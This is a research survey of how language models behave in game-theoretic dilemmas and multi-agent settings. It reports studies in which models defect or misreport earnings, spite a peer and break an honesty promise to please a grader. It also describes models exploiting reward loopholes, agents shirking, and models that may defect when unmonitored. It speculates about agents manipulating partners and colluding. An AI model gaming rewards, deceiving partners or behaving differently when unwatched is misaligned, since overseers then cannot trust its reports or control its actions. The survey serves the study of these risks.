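The wording of a dilemma can change a model's behaviour as much as the payoffs do. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine models in two-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public-goods game. Some prompts were neutral, while others put the model in a business where defecting meant misreporting earnings to a partner, violating users' privacy or using a polluting production process. In the main experiment, the partner either always cooperated or always defected. In some runs, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold.

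| Model | Cooperation, neutral prompt | Cooperation, moral prompt | Matches partner's last move, moral prompt | Stays above threshold when at risk, moral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 53% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 58% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 61% | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 56% | 100% |

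A model that ignored its partner would match the partner's last move about half the time. GPT-4o-mini came close to this rate and cooperated in most cases, so it behaved much like an agent with a fixed positive weight on its partner. As a result, it often fell below the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded most to its partner's moves, which is closer to the conditional cooperation that protects an agent from exploitation.

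Reasoning models did not always cooperate less in this test. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B cooperated least, but o3-mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, neither of which reasoned at length here.

Backmann and colleagues also paired some of the models with one another in the pollution scenario. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o remained fairly cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B rarely cooperated with anyone. A group of models from several developers may therefore contain both easily exploited agents and agents that will exploit them, even if nobody trained either kind on an other-regarding reward.

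### Tests of envy and guilt

Several studies have fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to language models. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used the ultimatum game, where players can reject low offers. Most of the models appeared to have less envy and more guilt than people. One exception, LLaMA 2 13B, rejected every offer. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma, with envy (α) of about 0.45 and guilt (β) of about 0.54, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people have at least as much envy as guilt.

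A responder with Gemma's estimated α of 0.45 should reject any offer below about 24 per cent of the total, but Gemma reportedly accepted every positive offer, which suggests an α near zero. Its guilt estimate is easier to interpret, since a player with a β above one half would rather share equally than keep more. If these estimates carried over to groups, exploitation would be a greater concern than spite.

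Models behave differently when prompts emphasise competition. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) told eight models that they were in a scored evaluation alongside another model. Each chose among four ways of allocating points, learned whether it was ahead or behind, and could then change its choice. In one version, option A gave the model 5 points and its peer 7, while option B gave them 4 and 2. Choosing B over A therefore lowered the model's score by one point and its peer's by five. Under inequity aversion, B is better only if α exceeds β by more than 0.5.

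Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Small consistently chose B. They defended it as fair or good for both players, although A gives both more. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral-Small as consistently cooperative, but its choice of B would count as spite under the definition used for trained agents if it brought no later gain.

Llama-4-Maverick went further in a version with these options:

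| Option | Model's points | Peer's points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

The model moved towards options that heavily penalised its peer, even when this left the model itself with fewer points. Envy can explain a move from A to B, but not from B to C or D, because the model is already ahead at B. To prefer C to B, an agent would have to value each extra point of lead more than two points of its own. The inequity-aversion formula excludes this desire to win by requiring β to be at least zero. The prompt may have encouraged the desire to win by presenting the task as a contest.

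Models will also punish unfairness towards others. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a model watched one player divide $30 with another. It could accept the division and keep $10, or give up part of that money to take away everything the first player had kept. Over 60 trials, several models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, paid to punish unfair divisions, somewhat as people do. *Outraged AI* (2025) used almost the same task, but punishing could require the model to give up as many as 9 of its 10 points.

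This design cannot separate a dislike of unfair treatment from envy. Suppose the first player keeps $25 and gives away $5, and punishing costs $2. The first player has $15 more than the judge, so an inequity-averse judge with no guilt would punish if its α were above 0.27. Researchers could separate the two motives by using sums small enough that even a player who keeps nearly everything has less than the judge.

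Instructions can directly produce levelling-down. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), some models were told "You only care about fairness between players", and they generally chose the option with the smallest gap between payoffs. In one game, the options were an unequal split or nothing for either player, so choosing the smallest gap left both with nothing. DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B declined that option, but most other models followed the instruction and chose it.

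### From test answers to behaviour in games

Fitted coefficients would be more useful if they predicted how a model behaves in other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this by giving models 24 personas with different priorities. The models answered 15 standard tests of preferences and then played three social dilemmas: a public-goods game, a game in which players must contribute enough to avert a collective loss, and a shared-resource game.

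Abels and colleagues estimated from the models' choices how much weight each model put on its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated habits that could be mistaken for preferences, such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the last action. An agent may cooperate because it cares about its partner, because it expects a favour in return, or because it misjudges what the partner will do.

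Preferences measured in the standard tests did not consistently predict play in the dilemmas, though models fitted to one dilemma had some success in predicting play in the others. The personas had roughly the intended effect, but the estimated weights varied between games and between language models. It would therefore be unwise to use an α from an ultimatum game to calculate whether a group of agents will start punishing one another. A prompt that tells an agent to value fairness also gives its designer less control over the effective weight than a formula in a training reward does.

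### Training on moral and shared rewards

According to Backmann and colleagues, earlier work on moral training, including a 2024 study of language models by Tennant and colleagues, shows that such training can encourage cooperation but also make agents easier for selfish ones to exploit. Tennant's earlier experiments with simple learners showed the same trade-off.

Studies that train several language models together have mostly used either each model's own reward or one reward for the whole group. Neither reward has a weight that changes with the situation, so these studies provide little evidence about spite or manipulation. However, in the pair of agents that Zhang and colleagues trained, one learned to leave the work to the other even though both were rewarded for the same outcome.

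### Would capable agents find a weight they can manipulate?

A selfish agent could benefit from making itself look poor to a partner that helps whoever has least. No published experiment shows language-model agents learning to do this to a partner trained on a non-linear reward. The closest evidence is about models that learn to pursue whatever their training rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's output. A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the two agree, so Højmark and colleagues made them disagree:

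1. They wrote two sets of false documents. One set stated that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

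The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early snapshot broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, and 24 per cent when they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly favoured the grader over other authorities. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little.

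Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The normal version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 33 points, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86.

Two further works offer an explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model. A habit that helps with one task is strengthened only when that task comes up, whereas thinking about the grader can help with every task, so it can dominate if training is varied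 enough, even if it is rare at first.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with public snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3's less varied training could explain this, but it also differs from the original model in many other ways.

None of these studies involved other-regarding rewards, but reward-seeking could undermine such rewards in two ways. First, an agent might try to reduce its own fairness penalty without becoming fairer. Suppose an agent has 10, its partner has 6 and β is 0.5, so the agent's reward is 8. If the agent can move 4 units to an account that counts towards its own payoff but not towards the comparison, its reward rises to 10 and its partner gains nothing. This is ordinary reward hacking, and the experiments on reward-seeking are directly relevant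 to it.

An agent might also manipulate a partner's weight. Any agent that wants a higher payoff has a reason to do this once it understands how the partner responds, even if it isn't reward-seeking. The evidence for this is less direct. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four training games with loopholes, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A partner that helps whoever reports the lowest payoff creates a similar loophole, so a capable agent would probably find it if the extra help arrived during training.

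It is less clear whether an agent would work out the trick during deployment against a partner it has never met, since it would need to know or guess the partner's rule. Describing the rule in a prompt is a poor test, because models may recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues observed this in GPT-5.5, which treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

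Their method could be adapted to avoid this. One copy of a model would learn from documents that its partner always tops up whoever has least, and another copy would learn that its partner gives a fixed amount. If the first copy then produced less or reported lower earnings than the second, the difference would measure the model's willingness to manipulate the weight.

### Why aligning each agent may not align the group

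Developers mostly test and train models one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish coordination failures, conflict and collusion between agents. Rewards that look harmless in a single agent can lead to all three. For example, agents that each want an equal share may leave a river dirty because they are satisfied when all are equally poor, and agents that each dislike being behind may keep fining one another.

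An other-regarding reward includes only the payoffs in its formula, so agents that value each other's payoffs but not those of outsiders can end up colluding. For example, if two sellers' agents each value the other's profit as much as their own, they will set prices as a cartel would, and their customers will pay more.

Another difficulty is that agents working for different owners usually can't verify one another's payoffs. Suppose two agents each have 10, but each believes the other has 14. Both have an α of 1, and either can give up 1 to destroy 3 of the other's payoff. Each expects an attack to raise its reward by 1. After both attack, each has 6 and believes the other has 10, so each still thinks it is 4 behind and has the same reason to attack again. With accurate information, neither would have attacked.

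Owners also have reasons to withhold or misstate such information, since an agent that appears poor may receive help. Even honest reports may not be comparable. If a purchasing agent counts money saved and a scheduling agent counts hours saved, someone has to decide how much money an hour is worth before anyone can say which agent is behind.

Finally, a group may meet agents with different training, and a single selfish agent can end cooperation. Testing a developer's agents only with each other does not show how they will fare against a competitor's.

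One objection is that these are mostly familiar problems on a larger scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own" and thought that proper controls on deployed systems could, for example, prevent agents from coordinating cyberattacks. This is a reasonable view of cyberattacks, where developers could prohibit what each agent is doing. It fits the example of mistaken envy less well, because each agent does what its reward favours, given its beliefs, and the harm comes from their combined actions.

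### What the alternatives require

A stronger objection is that designers could avoid these problems by not using non-linear other-regarding rewards. In most commercial uses, it doesn't matter whether one software agent earns more points than another, so fairness between agents is only a means of getting them to cooperate. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn about reward functions that mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will help achieve it. An inequality penalty can be such a mixture. An agent trained on it may keep reducing inequality when this no longer helps anyone cooperate.

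The main alternatives are contracts, monitoring and a single shared objective, and each works only under certain conditions.

A contract has to specify behaviour that both sides can observe, and someone has to enforce it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so the penalty must exceed 2. If the other side detects only one defection in four, the penalty must exceed 8. The agents must also be able to pay it, or their owners must be liable. An unenforced promise has less effect. In one scenario, Backmann and colleagues told models that they had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. Most of the nine models cooperated more in this scenario than in the other two, but none behaved morally throughout the study.

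Contracts nevertheless have an advantage over fairness rewards when agents have different owners. A contract can depend on a single observable act, such as delivering a file on time, whereas an inequity-averse agent needs to know how well everyone is doing. An owner can also read a contract, but usually can't inspect the reward that trained somebody else's agent. But no contract covers every situation, and an agent that puts some weight on others' payoffs may still restrain itself in situations the contract leaves out.

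Monitoring requires access to what agents do, a way to tell defection from bad luck, and the power to respond. A monitor that scores or penalises agents is also a kind of grader, and Højmark and colleagues include monitors in their definition. They warn that a reward-seeking model has no reason to behave as intended when it believes nobody is checking. An agent that cooperates only to satisfy a monitor could therefore defect whenever it thinks it is unmonitored.

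A shared objective is the simplest option for a group with one owner. It gives agents no reason to envy or exploit one another and no weight to manipulate. The owner still has to define success for the group and keep individual agents from becoming idle, either by estimating each agent's contribution or by arranging the work so that idleness lowers everyone's reward. Zarov and colleagues' results suggest that this is feasible for teams of up to nine agents.

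A shared objective is much harder to arrange when the agents have different owners. Two competing companies will rarely agree to train their agents on the sum of their profits, and competition law might forbid it if they did. They would also have to agree on how to divide the proceeds, because the sum doesn't determine who receives what. If the agents act for people with competing claims, such as patients waiting for appointments or households sharing a limited power supply, the distribution matters in its own right. Someone then has to choose a rule that favours the worst-off to some degree, and that rule is non-linear unless it fixes everyone's weights in advance. The designer can still apply the rule once, to the measured outcomes of the people concerned, without giving each agent its own envy and guilt terms.
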